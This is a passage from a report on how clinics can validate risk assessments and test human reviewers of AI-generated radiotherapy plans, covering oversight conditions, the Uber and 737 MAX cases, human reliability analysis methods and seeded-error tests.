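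The threshold for calling a risk high also needs checking. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, compared 62 studies and found cut-offs ranging from a risk priority number (RPN) of 20 to 300, partly because the scoring scales differed. Other studies treated the top 20% or 25% of their listed failures as high-risk. One group that used the top 20% repeated its analysis and got 20 high-risk failures, none of which had been among its original 25. Its remedies may have worked, or its scores may have been unstable. The number of high-risk failures can't show which, because a top-20% cut-off always labels some failures as high-risk.

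### How much validation a decision needs

Few organisations check their assessments this thoroughly. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) observe in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that several industries use numerical risk analysis widely, but that there is much less academic research on whether it is valid.

The harm that a risk assessment considers is often too rare to count, so most checks compare one group's judgement with another's. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book on the scientific basis of risk assessment, finds that such assessments do not in general meet the requirements of reliability and validity. One response is to stop trying to establish validity and ask only whether the analysis is useful. Shebl and colleagues would keep the meetings used in failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff from different professions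 work through a process together, but see no need to put a number on every potential failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (Shebl, Franklin, Barber and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 21 people who led medicines management teams in UK hospitals. Most liked the method's structure and its mix of professions, though some called it subjective and doubted its validity.

But people can find an analysis useful even when it is wrong. The antibiotic teams valued the exercise, yet their hospitals could still have spent money fixing the wrong failures. If managers use a ranking to decide what to fix, it matters whether another team would have ranked the failures differently.

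The other response is to test only what the decision depends on. Aven accepts that an assessment can meet the requirements under certain conditions, depending partly on its aim. A clinic deciding whether to limit the margins that its order form accepts needs to know whether wrong margins can happen and could do serious harm. A list that has passed checks by a second team and against old incidents is good enough for that. A clinic that wants to drop the physicist's review because wrong margins are "rare" needs a rate, which none of the five checks can supply without a count.

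This second view is more convincing, provided that the clinic uses the checks to find faults, not to certify the assessment. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, points out that defenders of numerical risk analysis rely on telling good analyses from bad ones, and calls that task "a black art". Publishing the results of the checks would make the task easier. A reader who knows that a second team found 17 of the 50 failures, and that nine of 22 incidents matched nothing on the list, can judge the assessment without having to trust the people who wrote it.

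The detection scores are the hardest to check this way, because both teams may trust the reviewer too much and an error the reviewer misses may never be reported as an incident. The clinic therefore has to test the reviewer directly.

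## Specifying what the overseer must do, and whether it can be done

Before a clinic can test its reviewers, it has to specify which problems they should catch. If a risk assessment describes the control only as "a human reviews the output", a physicist who glances at the dose figures and signs has carried out the control, whether or not the treatment plan is safe.

### Turning a review into a task

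In the margin experiment, Court and colleagues gave five physicists the clinic's planning directive, which listed the standard margins, and asked for a normal physics review. They withheld the Service Request, which contained the wrong entry, because they assumed that real reviewers might not check it. They also didn't mention margins, to avoid revealing what they were testing. Two of the five never commented on a margin. One physicist who had not flagged any margins started flagging them in a later round, after the subject had come up. That physicist could look for the error but apparently had not thought that doing so was part of the job.

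A usable specification states the error to catch, the information that reveals it, the decision, the action, the time available and the person responsible. An illustrative specification for the prostate margin follows.

| | Vague version | Version a clinic can test |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Anything wrong with the plan | A margin at least 2 mm away from the clinic's standard |
| Information | The plan | The standard margins, and the gap between the prostate and target outlines at the front and on both sides |
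| Decision | Is the plan acceptable? | Is any of the three gaps off by 2 mm or more? |
| Action | Reject the plan if necessary | Block the plan and return the order to the oncologist who approved it |
| Time | Before treatment | Three minutes, set aside in the schedule before the first session |
| Person responsible | The physics department | The physicist on the day's rota, who records the three measurements |

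The 2 mm limit and the choice of directions come from what went wrong in the experiment. The three physicists who checked margins found every wrong one, but they also flagged many correct ones. Two measured by hand, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. The third recreated the margins in the clinic's planning system, which draws them slightly differently from the tool. Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a difference of less than 1 mm between systems.

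The wrong margin was 3 mm too small at the front and sides of the prostate but only 1 mm too small at the back, where a reviewer measuring it could hardly tell an error from a quirk of the software. Telling physicists where to measure and how large a difference matters should reduce false alarms, though the clinic would have to test that too.

### The time budget

An overseer can prevent harm only if there is enough time to do so:

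spare time = time until harm becomes unavoidable − time to notice, understand, decide and act

A reviewer must check a treatment plan before the patient's first session, but the length of the reviewer's working day is usually the tighter limit. Suppose a physicist has 15 minutes per plan and the existing checks take 13. Three more minutes of measuring would put the physicist a minute over on every plan, so the physicist would probably skip some check.

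Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people even less time. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective.

The overseer of a moving car has only a few seconds to intervene. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The last column of the table is calculated from its figures. At 45 mph, the car needed about 22 metres to stop under the hardest braking the police found it capable of. Without braking, it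 covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so braking had to start at least 1.1 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Seconds left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator | 0.1 |
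| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone | None |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually | None |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer | None |

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, conclude that the operator had almost no time to take control. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The paper and the NTSB measure the available time from different moments. After the alert, it was impossible for the operator to take control in time. If she could have seen the pedestrian when the radar detected her, and needed 2.5 seconds (an invented figure) to notice, understand, decide and reach the brake, she would have had two seconds to spare.

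The safeguard could therefore work only if the operator watched the road continuously, without any prompt, in a car that had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber told operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but this operator was streaming a television show.

Uber's choices had made the operator the last safeguard. Its engineers held back emergency braking because they worried about false alarms, and expected her to step in. The company had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, while companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

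The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

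Assessors can also forget how long it takes to act. Chiodo and colleagues give an example that did not involve AI, the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019. The alarm did not call the fire brigade automatically or show exactly where the fire was, so a guard had to climb to the attic to check, which took six minutes. He went up the wrong stairs, and the fire brigade was not called until more than half an hour after the alarm.

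### Conditions for oversight and tests for barriers

Even with enough time, an overseer may be unable or unwilling to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
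- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone too tired or bored to keep paying attention lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions are sensible, but they require only "sufficient" power and knowledge. A team can't judge whether a physicist knows enough until it has named the error the physicist has to recognise.

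*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, adopted these conditions. Gaube and colleagues' framework, which came out of the seminar, describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The loop runs at several levels. For example, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while a clinical lead who sees the same mistake in many reports might suspend the tool for the affected patients.

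The framework comes with a template for recording who does what. When its developers filled in the template for a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three requirements: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Court and colleagues' margin experiment shows why all three matter. For half of the patients, they put "NonStandardMargin" in the name of any target with a wrong margin. The information was on the screen but made no difference to the results, possibly because the physicists did not expect to find a margin in a name. The physicists who flagged correct plans had noticed the margins but misread small differences.

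Changing the display can help overseers catch errors. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, four trainee oncologists caught 75% of the errors that researchers had planted in treatment orders. After the researchers changed how the screen showed the prescription, five new trainees caught all the planted errors. The numbers were small, and each of the first four trainees reviewed ten orders containing only two errors.

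The process industry has stricter rules. In layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards, engineers credit a safeguard only if it passes four tests. It must be specific, meaning it can prevent the particular harm by itself. It must be independent, so that whatever started the problem or broke another safeguard cannot disable it too. It must be dependable enough to justify the credit it gets, and it must be auditable, so that someone can inspect and test it.

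The table compares these lists and applies them to the margin check as the five physicists carried it out.

| What has to be true | Oversight condition | Barrier test | Margin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check targets a known error | Stated as a goal in the Dagstuhl template | Specific | No. Nobody asked for a margin check, and two physicists did not do one |
| The overseer can recognise the error | Epistemic access | Dependable | Partly. The outlines are visible but hard to measure |
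| The overseer can stop the harm | Causal power | Dependable | Yes, if the clinic has staff to make another plan |
| The overseer is alert and willing | Self-control, fitting intentions | Dependable | Probably, but a busy day could change that |
| The original fault does not also disable the check | None of the four | Independent | Only if the physicist measures the margin. The dose figures depend on the wrong entry |
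| Others can verify that the check works | Records in the Dagstuhl template | Auditable | No. A signature shows approval, not measurement |

Each list requires that an overseer be able to recognise a problem and act on it. Sterz and colleagues add motives, which matter for a human overseer but not for a mechanical safeguard such as a relief valve. The barrier tests add independence and proof. An overseer could meet all four oversight conditions today without anyone being able to show it, or to predict whether the overseer will still meet them next month.

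An overseer can easily lose independence when AI also supplies their information. Ringstad and colleagues suggest that an AI application could help control room operators work out what is happening when many alarms go off at once, but an operator who depends on that diagnosis cannot check it independently.

### Finding missing feedback with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can show what information an overseer lacks. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies it to AI that helps doctors diagnose disease from images.

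They first drew a diagram of the clinician, the AI and a module that explains the AI's reasoning, with arrows for the actions and information that pass between them. The clinician can ask for clarification, verify the diagnosis and make the final decision. They asked STPA's standard questions about each action and found 12 unsafe actions, including a clinician accepting a diagnosis without properly reviewing it. They then looked for causes, such as late or missing feedback and mistaken beliefs about the system, and found 22 scenarios that could lead to harm.

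The same steps work for the margin check. Approving a plan with the wrong margin is unsafe, but the dose figures look fine even when the margin is wrong. The physicist lacks a display that shows the margin the user typed beside the clinic's standard.

STPA can find a gap without showing how to fill it. Hagiwara and colleagues propose warning clinicians when different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis disagree. In their trial on 40 images of skin lesions, agreement between methods that highlight the important parts of an image averaged only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they count anything up to 0.4 as low. Most images would therefore trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers also did not test whether disagreement predicts wrong diagnoses or whether clinicians respond usefully to it.

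Sterz and colleagues describe a better-supported way to direct a person's attention. The AI gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, restricting the choice this way has made the combined decisions of the person and the AI more accurate.

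### An untested assumption: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing recognised that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The company rated this hazard "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

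The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor MCAS was using.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but with a simpler emergency than the one crews later faced. Its engineers moved the tail surface directly, as MCAS would have. The pilots saw a control wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier controls. They did not face the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

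On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the plane was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data also suggest that just before the crash, the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

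A different crew had flown the Lion Air plane on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely. The captain used the switches to turn the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. This shows that a crew could do the task, but falls well short of showing that crews would do it dependably. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none did what Boeing had assumed.

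Boeing made the mistake described earlier of counting the overseer in the severity rating, with serious consequences. Because it assumed pilots would respond quickly, it rated the hazard as less severe, which meant less demanding safety requirements for the equipment. The design then depended even more on a response that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that regulators develop validated ways to check assumptions about pilots.

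### Should a human be the last barrier?

Uber and Boeing each relied on a person to prevent a disaster without showing that people could do so reliably. Ringstad and colleagues think that approaches to AI risk often assume this reliability too. Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green's survey of 41 policy documents. Green wants evidence that people can oversee an AI system before anyone requires them to. Sterz and colleagues also find it ironic that organisations often adopt AI to make better decisions than people do, and then ask those same people to catch its mistakes.

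Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, such as groups of interacting AI agents. In such cases, adding a reviewer to the worksheet does not reduce the risk. The organisation instead needs a technical control, a slower process or a narrower use of the system.

But people also catch errors, including ones that nobody told them to look for. According to *Development and validation of a checklist*, an earlier study found that physics review was the planning step most likely to detect an error before it affected a patient. In the margin experiment, the physicists also reported poor outlines, missed dose limits and an artificial hip whose density needed correcting, none of which were among the errors the researchers had entered. The Lion Air crew that landed safely also handled a combination of alerts that Boeing's simulator tests had left out.

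That is a good reason to keep a human reviewer, but not to rely on one for errors that designers already know about. Court and colleagues' discussion group thought that default margins for each clinic would probably work best, followed by alerts when a user changes them. The group ranked checklists and automatic verification next, and training and warnings in the user guide last. Nobody has yet tested these proposals, but the developers are adding the default margins and alerts to the Radiation Planning Assistant.

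If software reliably checks the margin, the physicist can spend those three minutes looking for problems that no rule covers. The clinic should protect that time, but an open-ended review is not a barrier against any specific failure, so a team should not lower a risk's rating just because someone might notice the failure.

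## Predicting human error with human reliability analysis

Once a clinic has specified what a physicist must do to catch a wrong margin, it can ask how often the physicist will fail. Testing physicists is the best way to find out, but a clinic that is still choosing a tool may be unable to test them. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1960s, when they needed error rates for control room operators in accidents that had hardly ever happened. They developed human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for predicting the human error probability, which is the number of failures at a task divided by the number of opportunities to fail.

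### The common procedure

Most of the methods follow roughly the same steps.

1. Define the human failure event. The definition states what the person fails to do, and by when. For the margin check, the physicist fails to block a prostate plan with a wrong margin before the patient's first session.
2. Break down the task. The physicist has to remember to check the margin, look up the standard, measure the gaps, compare them and block the plan.
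3. Find the performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make an error more or less likely. Here they include unclear instructions and a three-dimensional shape that is hard to measure.
4. Choose a base rate, a published error probability for that kind of task under ordinary conditions.
5. Adjust the base rate, usually by multiplying it by a number for each factor.
6. Check for recovery. Somebody else may notice the failure in time, such as a physicist who checks the charts during treatment. A second check is worth less if whatever misled the first person also misleads the second, and some methods have equations for this.

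It helps to watch the work before analysing it. A procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysts visit the plant and walk through the task before they estimate any numbers. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an undated article by the consultancy Human Reliability, gives an example from intensive care. Nurses sometimes gave urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, and the nurses did not want managers to know, so an analyst who had only the written procedure would have analysed the wrong task.

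### Five methods and the sources of their numbers

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was published in 1983 as a handbook for nuclear control rooms. The analyst splits a task into small actions, such as reading a dial, and looks up the error rate for each one in a table. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) note in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that analysts still use these rates, often in other industries and with much newer technology.

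Later methods require less detail or a different kind. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) dates from 1985, and NRC's SPAR-H, which simplifies THERP, dates from 1995. The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, starts from how much control people have over their work. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) describe the newest of the five, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which NRC developed with the US power industry's research institute.

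| Method | What the analyst supplies | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | A list of small actions, and the conditions for each | Some data, but largely the judgement of the handbook's authors |
| HEART | One of nine task types, and how strongly each of 38 error-producing conditions applies | Published experiments, as interpreted by the developers |
| SPAR-H | Whether the task involves thinking, acting or both, and ratings of eight factors | THERP's tables |
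| CREAM | Ratings of nine working conditions, which point to one of four modes of control | Ranges that the developer set from the literature and judgement |
| IDHEAS | The ways a crew could fail, and answers to set questions about each | Estimates by a panel of experts |

CREAM's basic version gives very wide ranges. For "opportunistic" control, in which people react to whatever stands out, the range is 1% to 50%.

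Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is weak evidence that either is right, because the two methods are not independent. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) explains that SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis is THERP's median for a control room diagnosis within 30 minutes.

HEART's numbers have a broader basis, but many of them still rest on very little evidence. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), co-written by the method's creator, Williams, checked the multipliers against 30 years of newer research. Of about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources, 180 papers had usable error data from suitable participants. The review left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because it found no new evidence against them. It raised the multiplier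 for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. It also raised the multiplier for unnecessary people being present from 1.03 to 1.2, based on a single new study in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test with another candidate in the car.

### A HEART calculation for the margin check

HEART's formula for the human error probability (HEP) is:

HEP = base rate × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

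M is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate. A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that condition applies. The bracket goes from 1 (no effect on the error rate) when A is 0 to M when A is 1.

Suppose two analysts assess the margin check as the five physicists in the earlier experiment did it, without being told to look at margins. Both use HEART's original tables and pick the same two conditions: an ambiguous required standard of performance, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, and spatial information presented in a form that is hard to take in, which has a maximum of 8.

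| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | Fairly simple, but done rapidly or with scant attention |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Ambiguous standard | 0.2 of it applies: × 1.8 | 0.6 of it applies: × 3.4 |
| Hard-to-read spatial information | 0.1 of it applies: × 1.7 | 0.2 of it applies: × 2.4 |
| HEP | 0.06 | 0.73 |

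The first analyst reasons that physicists review plans every day, while the second reasons that the margin is one item among dozens and may get only a glance. Both views are reasonable, but the second estimate is 12 times the first. If a group of clinics produced 50 wrong margins a year, as in the earlier event tree, its reviewers would miss 3 of them by the first estimate and 37 by the second.

Court and colleagues tested five physicists, and two of them missed every wrong margin. With so few people, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 5% to 85%, so the experiment can't settle which of the two answers is right.

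### The same check in SPAR-H

SPAR-H has a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including software screens), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier that is applied to the base rate.

HEP = base rate × product of the multipliers

This can give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H has a second formula for cases with three or more unfavourable factors:

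HEP = (base rate × product) ÷ [base rate × (product − 1) + 1]

In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) define diagnosis as any thinking the task requires, even just deciding to act. They tell analysts to count both diagnosis and action unless there is a good reason not to. A factor should stay at its ordinary rating, with a multiplier of 1, unless the analyst knows enough to judge it and it drives performance.

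The first analyst applies that last instruction strictly. The clinic's planning directive lists the standard margins and the software has a measuring tool, so the analyst rates only complexity unfavourably, as "moderately complex", which has a multiplier of 2. The error probability for diagnosis is therefore 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Adding 0.001 for the action of blocking the plan gives a total of 0.021.

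The second analyst agrees about complexity but points out that the physicist has no instruction to check the margin. The analyst therefore rates the procedures "incomplete", which has a multiplier of 20. The measuring tool is also awkward to use on a curved shape, so the analyst rates the ergonomics "poor", which also has a multiplier of 20 in Blackman and colleagues' list. The product of all the multipliers is 800. The simple formula would give a probability of 8, and the second formula gives 8 ÷ 8.99 = 0.89.

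The two answers are 2% and 89%, both outside the range of 5% to 85% that fits the experiment. A third analyst could rate the procedures "poor" (5) instead of "incomplete", make no adjustment for ergonomics and get 10%, which is within the range.

Even the published values vary. The SPAR-H manual's table for actions lists a multiplier of 10 for poor ergonomics, while Blackman and colleagues list 20. Using 10 here would lower the second analyst's answer only to 0.80, because the second formula flattens out near 1.

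The experience factor may not suit this task either. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 10 for someone with less than six months' experience or training. The physicists in Court and colleagues' study had between three months and ten years of clinical experience, but their experience made no visible difference to whether they caught the wrong margins. Five people are too few to disprove the multiplier, but a clinic should not readily assume that its senior staff will catch what junior staff miss.

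### Testing the predictions against real crews

An analyst who already knew the experiment's result could easily choose ratings that came to 40%. A fair test therefore needs predictions from people who don't know the result. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major test of this kind on nuclear accident scenarios.

Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents in a full control room simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes used various HRA methods to predict how the crews would perform. The crews did not know in advance what would happen. The assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they saw any crew results, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

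In one accident, a tube bursts inside a steam generator and lets radioactive water into the steam system. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the base case. In a harder version, the radiation readings on the steam side also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not meet the study's criterion. The study defined failure the same way in both versions, so the loss of information was enough to cause these failures.

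In another accident, the steam generators lost their water supply while some level gauges gave false readings. Some crews watched the level trends but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water that they never worked out the real levels. They had enough time, so an analysis based mainly on time pressure would have missed the problem.

The teams' predictions for the same action varied widely, although every team had detailed descriptions and strict definitions. Some predictions were too optimistic about the hardest actions. One reason was that analysts ignored the thinking a crew had to do after choosing a procedure. Another was that some teams correctly identified what would make an action difficult but did not account for it in the probability they assigned. In many cases, the predicted probabilities did not rank the actions correctly by difficulty.

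No method was consistently conservative, yet regulators often assume that a simple method gives cautious answers and use it to screen out minor risks. The first analyst's estimate of 2% suggests that a clinic that chose SPAR-H as the cautious option could be making the same mistake.

The study was much better at revealing overly optimistic predictions for hard tasks than at testing predictions for easy ones. With no failures among 14 crews, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, using the same upper bound as for software tests. A predicted failure rate of one in 1,000 for the base case might therefore have been right or far too low.

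The teams' descriptions of how crews might fail were more accurate than their probability estimates. Teams that analyzed in detail how a crew could fail often anticipated what crews actually did, but their estimates were not consistently closer to the results than other teams'.

Most teams were too pessimistic in assuming that a crew that had failed one action would be more likely to fail the next. Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from running dry still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. New information had reached them in the meantime. A physicist who overlooks a wrong margin before the first session gets no such prompt, because nothing about the plan changes.

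Bell and Williams support HEART by citing an earlier phase of the study, in which it did about as well as more complicated methods. The final report also found that no method consistently outperformed the others. This is a fair reason to choose a quick method over a slow one, but little reason to trust the resulting estimate.

### Several teams using the same method

With one exception, only one team applied each method in the Halden study, so nobody could tell whether a poor prediction was due to the method or the team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on a follow-up that addressed this by having two teams apply each of four methods, while a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

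Four crews of five operators ran the scenarios on an American plant's training simulator. All four failed the hardest action, which followed a loss of cooling and seal water to the reactor's pumps. Three failed the second hardest, and none failed the third hardest. The easiest action, responding to a straightforward tube rupture, had no failures in three runs.

Most teams ranked the four actions correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. This is encouraging, but the ranking was fairly easy to get right because nearly every crew failed two of the actions and none failed the other two. Many teams still underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest action. The teams also disagreed considerably about the easiest, which suggests that analysts have no common view of how often people fail when conditions are good.

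For most actions, teams using the same method gave estimates within a factor of ten of each other. Liao and colleagues consider that better than might have been expected, and suggest that the teams had learned from the first study or knew American crews better. A factor of ten is still very large for a clinic. In the event tree, it is the difference between reviewers missing 4% of wrong margins and missing 40%.

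Much of the spread within a method came from the analysts' choices about how finely to divide the task, how long each step would take, which factors mattered and whether the crew would recover from a mistake. When a method had no factor for something important, some analysts stretched another factor to cover it and others didn't. The two imaginary analysts in the margin check differ in just these ways. The full report, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), found that the two studies largely agreed about the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

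A clinic can learn how much its analysts' choices affect the results by having two of them work separately and comparing their ratings before their final numbers. If they chose different task types, the clinic should report both results. Averaging 6% and 73% would give about 40%, which happens to match the experiment but would hide the analysts' disagreement about what the physicist is doing.

### What carries over to people overseeing AI

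The base rates come largely from trained people following procedures. In a control room, an alarm usually alerts the crew to a problem, and the crew has a written response to it. A physicist who reviews an AI-generated plan gets no alarm. Nearly every plan is sound, and a bad one looks as sound as the rest. The physicist must first suspect a problem, and there is little data on how often people fail to do so.

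Some of HEART's values could be seriously misleading for human oversight of AI. For example, HEART gives a base rate of one error in 50,000 for responding to a system with the help of an automated supervisor that interprets the situation accurately. An analyst might well use this rate for a clinician working with AI, but it applies only when the automated interpretation is right, and the clinician is there to catch the cases where it is wrong.

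HEART may also understate the effect of boredom. According to Bell and Williams, time pressure makes an error about 11 times as likely, and boredom only about 1.4 times. They acknowledge that the effect of meaningless work needs more research, because technology is making some jobs duller. If the multiplier for boredom is too low, HEART will predict too few errors in the kind of job that AI creates, in which someone checks hundreds of good outputs for each bad one.

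The usual definition of failure also leaves out false alarms. The three physicists who caught every wrong margin rejected many correct ones too, but their work would look perfect in an analysis that counted only missed errors. A clinic that cares about delays and wasted effort needs a second failure event, "rejects a correct plan", with its own factors and base rate.

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts could fit AI into existing methods by treating it as part of the interface, a source of complexity or a matter of training. But nobody set the multipliers for these factors with AI in mind, and the researchers would prefer new task types and factors. They think analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act and must then suddenly take control.

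They also doubt that a single error probability can describe such a person for long. As the AI improves, the overseer may come to trust it more, react more slowly and lose skill. An estimate from the tool's first month could be badly out of date after a year.

### Recent attempts to extend the methods

Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, applied a newer method called Phoenix to the Ethiopian Airlines crash described earlier. Phoenix maps the points at which a crew can go wrong and links each failure to causes such as stress or poor training. They divided the pilots' checklist into five tasks. One was holding the control column, and stress and distraction raised the probability of operating it incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Trimming the aircraft by hand, which the crew could not do, had the highest probability of error.

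Jafarli and Al-Douri take the results as evidence that the method suits aviation. This evidence is weak because they already knew which tasks the crew had failed. Skogstad and colleagues point out that AI is much easier to include in an analysis after an accident, when the analyst knows how every part of the system behaved. The aircraft's software also followed fixed rules, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the question of how AI itself can fail to future work.

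Human Reliability's article adapts SHERPA, a method that examines how each step of a task could go wrong, by listing the AI's and the person's steps in one sequence. For example, the AI flags a deviation, the operator reviews its recommendation and accepts or overrides it, the AI makes the adjustment, and the operator watches the result. The article adds factors such as how often the person has to intervene and whether the AI shows how confident it is. It doesn't assign multipliers to these factors, a more modest approach that is sensible given how few data there are.

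### Using HRA to find weak points

Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) argue in *Human Reliability Analysis* that HRA probably does more good as a way to find and roughly rank possible errors, so that designers and managers can make them less likely, than as a way to estimate a failure probability that supports a decision, such as whether to license a plant. The results of the two simulator studies also suggest this.

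In the margin check, for example, the two HEART analysts disagreed twelvefold about the error rate but named the same two problems. If the clinic removed the ambiguity with a written specification like the earlier one, the first analyst's figure would fall from 0.06 to 0.03 and the second's from 0.73 to 0.22. Making the spatial information easy to read would lower both figures slightly less. Either analyst would therefore tell the clinic to start with the instructions, which are also much cheaper to change than the software.

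HRA's rankings of checks can be trusted only when the differences are large. A clinic can reasonably conclude that a check nobody has asked for is weaker than one with a written standard and time set aside for it. It should not use HRA to choose between two similar checks, or to claim that its physicists miss 6% of wrong margins. If a decision depends on the miss rate, the clinic has to give its physicists some plans with wrong margins and count how many they catch.

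## Measuring how often overseers catch errors

In a seeded-error test, a tester hides known errors among normal cases, has the overseer review them all as usual, and counts how many errors the overseer misses. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need this kind of direct evaluation.

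### Designing the test

Researchers have published two such tests of the people who review the Radiation Planning Assistant's inputs and plans: *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) and the 2026 margin experiment by Court and colleagues. Together they show most of the decisions a clinic has to make.

1. Choose the errors from the FMEA. The 2023 team picked failures that had happened before, had a severity score above 3 and could be simulated. A clinic should add any failure that it rated low only because it expected a reviewer to catch it.
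2. Hide the errors among normal cases. Court and colleagues used 20 prostate plans, half of them for patients with difficult anatomy, so that the physicists had other problems to find. The "correct" cases must really be correct, or a good catch will count as a false alarm.
3. Use the real interface and the real workload. A reviewer who normally has 15 minutes per plan should have 15 minutes in the test.
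4. Keep the target secret. The 2023 team told participants that they were evaluating the system's usability. A department testing its own staff can announce that tests will happen during the year without saying when, or what to look for.
5. Decide in advance what counts as a catch. It should be an action that would protect the patient, such as blocking the plan for the right reason.
6. Record what the reviewer does with every correct case as well. A reviewer who rejects everything never misses an error.

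If the clinic seeds errors into live work, it also has to make sure that a seeded plan can't reach a treatment machine. The easiest way is to assign the plan to a fictitious patient who has no appointment.

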